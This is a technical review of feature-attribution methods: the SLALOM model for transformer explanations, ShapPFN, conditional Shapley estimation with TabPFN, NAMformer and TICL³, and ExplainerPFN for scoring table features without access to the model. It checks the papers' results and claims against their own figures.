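$$F - F_{\text{without } i} = \frac{\alpha_i\,(v_i - F)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

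A token therefore supports the prediction if its value is above the current average. Leemann and colleagues derive nearly the same expression, $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, as the derivative of the output when a token fades out. But they drop the $F$ and rank tokens by $v_i e^{s_i}$, which they call the linearized score.

This shortcut can reverse the ranking. If we replace B with a word C that has the same importance but a value of +1, the output for "A C" is (2 + 3) / 4 = 1.25. The linearized scores are 2 for A and 3 for C, so C appears to support the output more than A does. But removing C raises the output to 2, while removing A lowers it to 1. The shortcut works better when the output is close to zero or when positive and negative words are mixed.

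### Tests on synthetic data

Leemann and colleagues first checked whether transformers can learn an additive rule. They gave ten words fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, generated texts averaging 15 words, and drew each text's label with the probability implied by the sum of its word weights. Versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 trained on these texts gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, and adding layers didn't help. An ordinary fully connected network came close to the true sums.

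These models had position information and extra tokens such as the class token, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The result may also partly reflect the training texts. About 95% of the texts had between 10 and 20 words, so the average predicted the label nearly as well as the sum did, and texts that contained only "perfect" almost never occurred.

They then fitted simple formulas to the outputs of the trained transformers. For a one-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.07 for SLALOM and 0.26 for a linear model. For a 12-layer BERT, it was 0.19 against 0.45. The gain was smaller for GPT-2, with 0.20 against 0.26 at 12 layers. An additive model with separate weights for each position did worse than the linear model throughout. It contains the linear model as a special case, so its higher error must come from how they fitted it.

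In a reverse test, the researchers generated data from a known SLALOM with 200 words, trained transformers on it and fitted SLALOM to the results. Across three architectures and four depths, the mean squared error of the recovered scores never exceeded 0.017. This confirms that transformers can learn SLALOM-like rules and that the fitting works when the data follow such a rule.

### Tests on trained language models

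Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of AttnLRP, the next best method in a comparison that included LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient methods.

SLALOM-fidel's advantage over KernelSHAP may not come entirely from its softmax formula. SLALOM-fidel trains on texts with up to five tokens removed, which closely resemble the test texts, while KernelSHAP is also fitted to texts with most tokens missing. If every token in a 200-token review has a small share of the weight, removing ten hardly changes the other shares. SLALOM's formula is then nearly additive, so an additive model with one score per token, fitted to the same samples, should do almost as well. It would do worse if a few words held most of the weight. Comparing the two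 models on identical samples would settle how much the softmax formula contributes.

The next table shows deletion and insertion tests. Here the scores measure how far the output falls below its original level, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. The scores are averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the SLALOM rows use the linearized score. The times are for one explanation of a six-layer model, with 5,000 samples for SLALOM, LIME and SHAP.

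| Method | IMDb deletion | IMDb insertion | Yelp deletion | Yelp insertion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.032 | 0.687 | 0.021 | 3.8 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.049 | 0.801 | 0.029 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.094 | 0.663 | 0.053 | 3.9 |
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.032 | 0.854 | 0.018 | 11.6 |
| AttnLRP | 0.850 | 0.041 | 0.788 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.172 | 0.502 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.02 |

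SHAP did best or tied for best on all four tests, although it gives only one score per token. LIME's low average comes mostly from its results on GPT-2. SLALOM-fidel, the best method at predicting small changes, did poorly on the deletion test on Yelp, perhaps because that test removes far more tokens than the five removed in its training samples.

SLALOM-eff also beat LIME and SHAP on a fully connected network without attention, with a deletion score of 0.960, compared with 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. Good removal scores are therefore not evidence that SLALOM captures how attention works. Its clearest practical advantage is speed. On BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, SLALOM-eff took 0.6 seconds for 1,000 samples, while LIME took 16 and SHAP took 25. AttnLRP is even faster where its rules cover the model, but SLALOM needs only the model's outputs.

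For larger models, the evidence is about plausibility, or how well the scores match human judgment. SLALOM's linearized scores separated the words that people had marked in Yelp reviews from the rest with an AUROC of 0.74 for BLOOM and 0.80 for BERT, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For Mamba, which doesn't use attention, the figure was 0.54. Leemann and colleagues also fitted SLALOM to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, using 500 samples for each, but showed only example maps.

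In a case study on BERT, SLALOM gave words such as "somehow", "probably" and "surprised" high importance and strongly negative values, although they aren't clearly negative. Four small edits to a review, including adding some of these words, changed its classification from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially the same.

### How far the theorem reaches

Depth and MLPs don't weaken the theorem by themselves, because every layer treats identical vectors identically. A class token does. Suppose it attends equally to itself and to $n$ words, its own value vector is (1, 0), and a word with weight $w$ has the value vector (0, $w$). The attention output is

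$$\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\; \frac{\sum_i w_i}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the second number by the first gives the sum of the weights. For "A A", where each A has a weight of 2, the output is (1/3, 4/3), and the division gives 4. If the vocabulary is finite and text length is limited, a wide enough MLP can perform this division for every possible text.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to count repeated tokens. With an extra token at the start of each sequence, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy on sequences of ten tokens. But Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, proved that recovering a count from a softmax share requires an MLP whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text.

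Position information also breaks the proof, since the copies of a word no longer start out identical. Leemann and colleagues reply that the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size can memorize. This argument is weak, because a network doesn't have to memorize what it can compute by a rule. For example, an additive model handles all those texts with one weight per word. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves that with learned position vectors and a fixed number of tokens, transformers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, including additive functions.

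Training may still fail to find such solutions, and long texts make them harder. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues studied models like GPT-2, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. If position information fades with distance, repeating the last token changes the final vector less and less as the text grows. Transformers thus tend strongly toward averaging, but the theorem doesn't rule out sums in the models people use.

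The theorem also doesn't show that additive explanations fit badly. LIME only has to approximate the model on partial versions of one text, and the theorem sets no minimum error for that. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) fitted one score per sentence to predict how removing sentences from a source text affects a language model's answer. They found these linear fits "often quite faithful" for Llama-3-8B, in one case using 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

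Where additive fits do fail, an alternative to a second score per token is to score combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds scores for a small number of combinations, which improved the reconstruction of model outputs by up to 20%. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it detects that "never" and "fails" act together, which SLALOM cannot express.

Shapley values remain valid because they are defined for every function. If the empty text has an output of 0, each word in "A A" has a Shapley value of 1, while A alone has a value of 2. Both results divide the output correctly, but it would be a mistake to use the 2 from one text to predict the output for another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that if a model is additive, Shapley values exactly recover the separate effect of each feature. Otherwise,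 the scores for single features also include interactions between features.

The theorem matters even less for images and tables, because it compares inputs of different lengths. A table with 12 columns always has 12 cell tokens, so a model that averages one number per cell can multiply by 12 to get a sum. Filling in missing cells from other rows keeps the number of tokens fixed. Masking patches in a ViT changes how many tokens receive attention, so averaging could matter there, but Leemann and colleagues tested SLALOM only on text. A transformer for tables can even be additive by design, as ShapPFN is.

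## ShapPFN: a table model whose prediction is a sum of feature scores

ShapPFN is a tabular foundation model, a transformer trained once on a huge number of artificial tables. It predicts the unknown labels in a new table by using the labeled rows as context, without changing its weights. A conventional table model, such as a random forest, has to be trained on every new table. The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained its second version on about 100 million tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, this version took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed tree-based methods that had four hours for tuning.

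### Reading a table cell by cell

TabPFN v2 rescales each column and turns its cells into vectors. It adds a random vector for each column, because two columns with the same values in a different order would otherwise be hard to tell apart. In every layer, each cell attends first to the other cells in its row, then to the cells of its column in other rows. The labels form one more column, which is blank for the new rows, and the model normally computes its prediction from the blank cell.

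Suppose a bank has a table of past loans with each borrower's income, debts and whether they defaulted. A new applicant's income cell first receives information from the applicant's debts, then from the incomes of past borrowers, whose cells already include information about whether those borrowers defaulted. New rows attend only to labeled rows, so one applicant's prediction doesn't depend on who else is applying. After several layers, the income cell's vector still belongs to the income column but reflects the whole table.

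This design requires a lot of computation for large tables. With $R$ rows and $C$ columns, the computation in each layer grows with $CR^2 + RC^2$, according to *InducedTFMs* (2026). For 10,000 rows and 100 columns, that is about 10 billion comparisons. Many newer models therefore compress each row into a single vector before comparing rows, which reduces the number to 100 million. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) does this and handles up to a million rows. ShapPFN's approach would not carry over directly to such a model, because it needs a separate final vector for every column. Even TabPFN v2 does not provide this by default, because it puts two columns into one token.

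### A base term and one contribution per column

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built ShapPFN from nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of the cell-by-cell design. They kept its three transformer layers and replaced its output layer with two new ones. The first averages the final vectors of the known labels and turns the result into a base term $b$, which is the same for every new row. The second turns each cell of the new row into a contribution $\phi_i$ for each class. The class score, before its conversion to a probability, is

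$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x)$$

This formula guarantees that the base term and the contributions add up to the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the contributions are Shapley values. Suppose the model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ from two independent columns with mean 0, and the base term is 0. For a row with the value 1 in both columns, the output is 4. The Shapley values are 3 and 1, but 4 and 0, or −6 and 10, have the same sum. The network can produce any of these pairs because each cell's vector contains information about the whole row.

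Sena and Azevedo therefore added a consistency loss to the usual classification loss. For a coalition $S$ of columns, they keep the row's values in $S$ and fill the other columns with values from $K$ random rows. The average output over these $K$ versions should equal the base term plus the contributions of the columns in $S$. For $m$ sampled coalitions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S} w_S \Bigl( b + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr) \Bigr)^2 $$

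where $x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}$ holds the values from random row $k$, and the weights $w_S$ are KernelSHAP's. In a table with five columns, coalitions of one or four columns have weight 0.2, and coalitions of two or three have weight 0.067.

In the example, keeping only the first column gives an average output of 3, and keeping only the second gives 1. Contributions of 4 and 0 are each off by 1, so each squared error is 1. Contributions of 3 and 1 match both outputs, so the loss is zero.

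### Where the loss comes from

The idea comes from ViaSHAP, which Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues introduced in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025). ViT Shapley uses nearly the same loss to train an explainer for a separate target model, whereas in ViaSHAP the explainer is also the predictor. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that perfectly minimizes the loss outputs the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. Intuitively, moving credit from one column to another leaves the prediction unchanged, so whatever function the network has learned, it can still output the contributions with the smallest regression error, which are the Shapley values.

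The loss can also change the function itself. If columns interact, some error remains even with exact Shapley values, as in the "not bad" example. Training can reduce this error by making the predictor more additive, which could hurt its accuracy. In Sena and Azevedo's tuning runs, raising the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 50 lowered the ROC-AUC (also called AUROC) from 0.829 to 0.777. ViaSHAP's Shapley values, by contrast, became more accurate as the weight increased, and its predictions worsened only at extremely large weights.

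ViaSHAP trains a new network for each table and replaces missing values with the column's average. Alkhatib and colleagues tested it on 25 datasets. One version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank of all the methods tested, though its lead over the tree-based methods XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions with ordinary fully connected networks did significantly worse. The Kolmogorov–Arnold version also predicted better than the same network trained without the Shapley loss, so adding the loss doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. This version's scores were closer to the true Shapley values than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same model.

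### Accuracy and speed

Sena and Azevedo tested ShapPFN's predictions on 45 classification tables and compared its contributions with KernelSHAP's scores on 14 of them. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in KernelSHAP's scores that the contributions account for.

| Model | Mean ROC-AUC | $R^2$ with KernelSHAP | Rank correlation with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapPFN | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
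| ShapPFN without the consistency loss | 0.837 | 0.179 | 0.687 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.848 | – | – |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.872 | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.851 | – | – |
| Single decision tree | 0.714 | – | – |

ShapPFN predicts as well as nanoTabPFN on average, so building in the contributions doesn't reduce accuracy overall, but results vary more on individual tables. ShapPFN scored 0.852 against nanoTabPFN's 0.927 on a table about diseased trees, and 0.822 against 0.762 on a table of German credit applications. ShapPFN trails TabPFN v2, but so does nanoTabPFN, which is much smaller than TabPFN v2 and had far less pretraining. No one has shown that the method works equally well in a full-size model.

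The contributions add up to the class score with or without the consistency loss, but they match Shapley values very closely with it and poorly without it. Eight of the 14 tables were also used for tuning, but the average $R^2$ on the other six is 0.970, so tuning doesn't explain the close match. KernelSHAP used the same kind of replacement as the training loss, so the comparison shows that ShapPFN learned the Shapley values it was trained to produce, but not whether random replacement is the right way to remove a column.

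For 50 rows, KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average and ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. Three slow tables account for almost 90% of KernelSHAP's total time, but its median was about 114 seconds, and the typical speedup was still more than a thousandfold. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 also makes ordinary Shapley value estimation up to 120 times faster by storing the keys and values of the labeled rows instead of recomputing them for every coalition.

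The main limitation is that ShapPFN was pretrained only on small tables, with two to five features, two classes and at most 200 rows. The prediction tests included tables with up to 77 columns, but the comparison with KernelSHAP stopped at 11 because KernelSHAP was too slow on the wider ones. ShapPFN's feature contributions could be much less accurate on wider tables. Pretraining on wider tables seems feasible, since the whole pretraining took about 50 minutes, though nanoTabPFN's took only 4.

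### Two identical columns

Marginal removal fills in missing columns from random rows, while conditional removal uses only rows that match the known values. The difference shows in a table with two identical columns, where the model outputs the value in the first column and doesn't use the second. Both columns have a mean of 0 and a value of 1 in the row we want to explain, so the model outputs 1.

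| Columns kept | Output with marginal removal | Output with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The two methods differ only when we keep just the second column. Marginal removal fills the first column with random values, which average 0. Conditional removal uses only rows where the second column is 1, and in those rows the first column is also 1. Under conditional removal, the second column therefore raises the output by 1 when we add it before the first column and by 0 when we add it after, for an average of 0.5.

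Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use almost the same example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for marginal removal. They distinguish a property of the world from the number entered into the program. The two columns may always change together in the world, but entering a different number for the second column doesn't change the output, so that column should get no credit for it.

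Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a loan model and used each kind of Shapley value to rank every applicant's features. They then set the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know which inputs the model uses.

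Their second case was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a sparse linear regression, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread credit across the group and so recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. The goal here is to learn about biology, so it doesn't matter which of the correlated genes the model used. However, marginal values also improved when the researchers used a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes.

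Conditional values can also reveal indirect use of a feature. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, but body mass index still received credit in the conditional values because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. A similar check could show whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive attribute that its developers left out. Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal values by default for tree-based models and adding conditional values when the correlation between columns is meaningful. ShapPFN offers only marginal values.

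### Estimating conditional Shapley values with TabPFN

Conditional removal has a practical drawback. As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, it requires an additional model of how the columns relate to each other. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN for this. The target model can be anything, since TabPFN only estimates what the target would output on average if it knew some of the columns:

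$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Since a regression with squared error learns such averages, they estimate $v(S)$ as follows:

1. Run the target model on the training rows and use its outputs as labels.
2. Give TabPFN these labels and only the columns in $S$.
3. Ask it to predict the label of the row to be explained.
4. Repeat this for every coalition and apply the Shapley formula.

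In the example with two identical columns, the output equals the second column in every training row. Given only that column, TabPFN would therefore predict 1, as conditional removal requires.

A table with 14 columns has 16,384 coalitions, so training a separate neural network for each would take too long. TabPFN needs no training, only a new set of context rows. Olsen and Christensen compared it with older methods on real datasets. The true Shapley values for these datasets are unknown, so they measured the average squared difference between the target's full prediction and the estimate of $v(S)$. A lower error is better, but even a perfect estimate would have an error above zero.

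| Dataset | Target model | TabPFN: error | TabPFN: time | Best older method: error | Best older method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 columns | Smooth regression | 1.142 | 4 minutes | 1.180 | 12 hours |
| Diabetes, 10 columns | Linear regression | 0.125 | 12 minutes | 0.126 | 2 seconds |
| Wine, 11 columns | Random forest | 0.129 | 29 minutes | 0.071 | 9 hours |

On Abalone, TabPFN was slightly more accurate than the best older method, a neural network that generates missing values, and much faster. For the linear target on Diabetes, fitting a linear regression for each coalition did as well as TabPFN and took two seconds. TabPFN did clearly worse on Wine, where the target was a random forest. A random forest's output changes in steps, which other random forests imitate better. On Adult, which has 14 columns and another tree-based target, TabPFN was slightly less accurate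 than the tree-based methods but took three days instead of 35. A version that runs TabPFN once per prediction instead of eight times reached about the same error in 11 hours. The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the older methods on ordinary processors.

Treating the columns as independent, which amounts to marginal removal, gave an error of 9.144 on Abalone, whose numerical columns have an average correlation of 0.89. This shows how much the two kinds of removal can differ when columns are strongly correlated. It doesn't mean that marginal Shapley values are wrong, since they measure something different.

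As a shortcut, Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the complete training table and marking the removed columns as missing only in the row to be explained. This gave an error of at least 5.8 on Abalone. They suspect that TabPFN's pretraining included too few tables with entire columns missing. A model that can handle missing cells is therefore not necessarily a good tool for removing features. Adding training rows with the same columns missing helped considerably, but separate predictions for each coalition were still more accurate.

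### Terms that depend on a single column

The feature contributions that ShapPFN adds up are hard to inspect. Two applicants with the same income can get different income contributions, because the transformer computes each contribution from the whole table. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) object in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* that ShapPFN therefore has no explicit rule for how a feature affects the prediction.

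NAMformer, by Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, has such a rule for part of its prediction. It is a transformer that trains separately on each table. Before any attention takes place, it sends each column's vector through its own one-layer network. The output of this network depends only on that column, so one can plot it as a curve. An ordinary transformer then adds a term for everything that depends on combinations of columns:

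$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j) + G(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

Under this formula, $G$ could account for the whole prediction and leave the curves meaningless. NAMformer therefore drops each term at random with probability 0.1 during training, so the curves have to be useful when other terms are missing. Thielmann and colleagues show that if all terms but one are dropped, the best curve for the remaining column is the average label at each of its values.

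This average is conditional, so a column can again get credit for what a correlated column does. With two identical columns, each curve would learn the full effect of 1, and $G$ would have to subtract 1 to get the total right. The argument also relies on training steps that leave a given curve on its own, which almost never occur. If the terms drop out independently in a table with eight columns, this happens in only about one step in 100 million.

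The simulations are better evidence. Thielmann and colleagues generated data from known curves plus the product of all columns, then compared the learned curves with the true ones. With nine columns, the average $R^2$ was 0.83 for the best version of NAMformer, 0.51 for a neural network with separate curves but no interaction term, and 0.30 for a classical additive model. On eight real datasets, NAMformer predicted about as well as the same transformer without the curves. Its curves are easier to check than ShapPFN's contributions, but they don't add up to the prediction, because $G$ is not divided among the columns.

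GAMformer, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the interaction term, so it can't represent interactions between columns. It estimates all the curves for a new table in one pass. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer as the first foundation model for additive models.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, gives every row its own linear rule. It first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions on the whole table. For each new row, it then finds the training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the errors that remain on them. Adding the two models gives a coefficient $W_j$ for each column, and the column's contribution is

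$$\phi_j = W_j\,(x_j - \text{mean of column } j)$$

Chen and colleagues give the same formula for the marginal Shapley values of a linear model. TICL³'s contributions are therefore exact Shapley values for its linear score, so it needs no consistency loss. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points. But the foundation model still selects the similar rows and supplies the predictions that the rule imitates, so the contributions don't explain why the rule has those coefficients.

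## ExplainerPFN: scoring table features without access to the model

KernelSHAP has to run the target model on many altered rows, and ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so an outside auditor often can't use either. A regulator might receive a file of past loan applicants with the default risk that a bank's model assigned to each, but have no way to submit new applicants, compute gradients or obtain example explanations. ExplainerPFN, which Fonseca and Stoyanovich introduced in 2026, produces Shapley-style scores from such a file alone. Like ShapPFN, it is a tabular foundation model, built on TabPFN.

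### One token per row

ExplainerPFN turns each row, together with the model's prediction for it, into one token. This token mixes all the columns, so the input has to indicate which column to score. ExplainerPFN does this by moving that column to a fixed position in the table before encoding the rows. For example, to score debts after scoring income, we move debts into that position and run the network again. A table with ten columns therefore needs ten runs, each producing the scores for one column.

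For each row, the encoder outputs probabilities for a series of buckets, each covering a small range of possible scores. The attribution is the mean of this distribution:

$$\hat\phi = \sum_b p_b\, c_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the probability of bucket $b$ and $c_b$ is the score at its center. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for buckets centered on −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the attribution is 0.03.

### Pretraining on models with known scores

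We can't compute the Shapley values of a hidden model, but we can compute them for models that we train ourselves. Pretraining uses a large number of these:

1. Draw a random causal graph with two to ten variables. Each new variable attaches to a randomly chosen earlier one or to that variable's parent.
2. Generate a table by passing random values along the graph through functions such as logarithms, sines and steps. One variable becomes the label and the others become columns, some of which may have no connection to the label.
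3. Train a small network to predict the label, and compute its Shapley values.
4. Give ExplainerPFN only the columns and the network's predictions, and train it to output the Shapley values.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich varied the Shapley estimator and its random seed so that ExplainerPFN wouldn't learn the quirks of one procedure. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP scores can differ substantially between runs on the same model and row.

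A well-trained network of this kind outputs an average. For row $i$ and column $j$ of a table $X$ with predictions $\hat y$, it approximates

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i^j(f) \,\big|\, X, \hat y\bigr]$$

where $f$ ranges over the pretraining models that could have produced these predictions. The result depends on which models were common in pretraining, and the auditor's hidden model may be unlike any of them.

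### Three corrections

The raw scores don't add up to the prediction, so ExplainerPFN adjusts them in three steps. It first subtracts the average of all scores in the table, because contributions measured from the average prediction must sum to zero over all rows. It then multiplies all scores by the same factor, so that their standard deviation equals the predictions' standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of columns. Finally, it splits any remaining difference in each row equally among the columns, as ViT Shapley does with patches.

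For example, suppose the average prediction is 0.30, a row's prediction is 0.48, and its three scores after the first two steps are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.03. They add up to 0.12 instead of 0.18, so each rises by 0.02, even if the model ignores that column.

The second step assumes that the scores of different columns vary independently. If two identical columns share the credit equally, each column's scores vary half as much as the predictions, but the formula sets this to 71%. Because this step scales every column by the same factor, it can't fix one column's scores being too large compared with another's, which Fonseca and Stoyanovich name as a main weakness of the method. On synthetic tables, the third correction alone gave worse results on average than no correction, while all three together improved the scores.

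### Results on eleven tables

Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained a random forest on each of 11 tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and computed its exact SHAP scores. They then correlated these with ExplainerPFN's scores across all rows and columns. The baselines were few-shot surrogate explainers, ordinary models that learn to predict SHAP scores from two to ten rows with known scores. TabPFN was the strongest baseline with ten examples, and its results appear in the last three columns.

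| Table | Columns | ExplainerPFN, no examples | TabPFN, 2 examples | TabPFN, 4 examples | TabPFN, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote authentication | 4 | 0.897 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.903 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.643 | −0.047 | 0.483 | 0.531 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.580 | −0.056 | 0.181 | 0.459 |
| Contraceptive choice | 5 | 0.479 | 0.080 | 0.527 | 0.446 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.641 | −0.117 | 0.405 | 0.448 |
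| Annealing | 6 | 0.443 | −0.120 | 0.226 | 0.517 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.317 | 0.034 | 0.139 | 0.732 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.177 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.232 |
| German credit | 7 | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.156 | 0.247 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.397 | 0.190 | 0.845 | 0.962 |
| Flags | 10 | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.540 | 0.531 |
| **Average** | | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On average, ExplainerPFN is about as good as TabPFN given six to eight example explanations. With ten, TabPFN does better on seven of the 11 tables, though only barely on the banknotes table. An auditor who can get even ten explanations from the model's owner should usually use them with TabPFN instead.

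Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its figures support. Fonseca and Stoyanovich write that surrogates reach high fidelity with as few as two examples, but no surrogate with two examples scored above 0.42 on any table. They count four tables on which ExplainerPFN beats every surrogate, but the figures show three: hepatitis and the two heart tables.

The ExplainerPFN paper also presents Abalone, a table of shellfish measurements, as the worst case, although the correlations for German credit and Flags are lower. According to the paper, ExplainerPFN ranked Abalone's columns correctly and mainly got the magnitudes wrong, but the paper's own results show that the ranking was also part of the problem. Agreement between the two methods on the top two of Abalone's seven columns, measured as the number of columns both chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.10. This was the lowest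 score of all the tables, and two random pairs would average 0.21.

ExplainerPFN's performance falls as the number of columns rises (rank correlation −0.83). On synthetic tables with 50 columns, its scores had an average correlation with SHAP of only 0.13, which is unsurprising because the pretraining graphs had at most ten variables. Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest trusting the scores mainly on tables with up to about eight columns whose correlations cause no numerical problems. This rule is not safe, because ExplainerPFN did badly on the German credit table, which has seven columns with an average correlation of only 0.10 between them.

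It also performed poorly on a table with only four columns. In a case study on 2018 US census data from Alabama, a neural network predicted who had public health insurance from age, education, income and sex. ExplainerPFN's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with SHAP's. It usually got the direction of each column's effect right but greatly overstated the effect of age.

Real tables differ from the pretraining tables in ways that may explain part of the gap. The UCI columns are more strongly correlated (0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 in the pretraining tables), and their distributions are much more lopsided.

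The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative that needs no more information than ExplainerPFN does. We could train our own model to imitate the predictions in the file, then run KernelSHAP on that model. Without this baseline, we don't know how much the pretraining on Shapley values contributes. Speed is also a weak argument for ExplainerPFN, which was more than ten times faster than SHAP for a random forest with 500 trees, but slower for a small neural network.

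### What the predictions leave open

Even a perfect network couldn't always recover the hidden model's scores. In the earlier table with two identical columns, one model might output the first column, another the second, and a third their average. All three make the same prediction for every row. For a row with the value 1 in both columns, their marginal Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and we can't tell from the file which pair is right.

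More rows of the same kind wouldn't help, but a single query with 1 in the first column and 0 in the second would separate the three models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that if incompatible explanations imply the same observations, those observations can't establish which one is true. A prior can still select an explanation, but it can't establish that the explanation is true. ExplainerPFN's pretraining acts as a prior. If it gives the three models equal weight, the best answer is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for two of them.

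In a related but distinct finding, *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) showed that models which perform about equally well on a task can have different explanations. Such models may still make different predictions for individual rows, so a file of predictions could help distinguish them.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed that a model's Shapley values depend on which of its outputs we explain. Take a model that computes the score $1 + x_1 + x_2$ and converts it to a probability with the cumulative normal curve. The columns are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. For a person who is average in both columns, both Shapley values are 0 if we explain the score, but the paper's formulas give 0.14 and 0.05 if we explain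 the probability. Knowing that a column is average removes uncertainty, which raises the expected probability on this part of the curve. An auditor therefore has to know whether the file contains scores, probabilities or final decisions.

### Scores that the file does determine

Fonseca and Stoyanovich respond to the problem by aiming for scores that are "true to the data" instead of "true to the model". Chen and colleagues call conditional Shapley values true to the data and marginal ones true to the model. Like Janzing and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional values can credit features the model never uses.

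The ambiguity affects only the marginal values. To compute them, we need the model's output for combinations that may not occur in the table, such as 1 in one column and 0 in its copy. Conditional values use only averages of predictions for rows that do occur, so all three models in the example have the same conditional values, (0.5, 0.5). With enough rows, we can therefore estimate conditional Shapley values from a table and its predictions alone.

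This contradicts two claims by Fonseca and Stoyanovich. They write that existing conditional methods also need access to the target model. Some do, but the regression method that Olsen and Christensen used with TabPFN needs only the target's outputs for the training rows. They also describe ExplainerPFN as the first method to estimate Shapley-style scores without the model or any example scores. Mase, Owen and Seiler had already done this in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021). To value a coalition of columns, their method finds the rows that resemble the person being scored on those columns and averages the predictions for those rows. They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

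ExplainerPFN's scores aren't conditional Shapley values. Where Fonseca and Stoyanovich say how they computed their reference scores, they used KernelSHAP or replacement values from the training rows, and both methods give marginal Shapley values. ExplainerPFN therefore seems to estimate an average of marginal values over many possible models, which can differ from the conditional values. Suppose two normally distributed columns have means of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and every prediction equals the first column. Only one linear model fits these predictions, so averaging over linear models gives marginal values of (1, 0) for a row with 1 in both columns. The conditional values are (0.6, 0.4), because the expected prediction given only the second column is 0.8.

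### What an auditor could conclude

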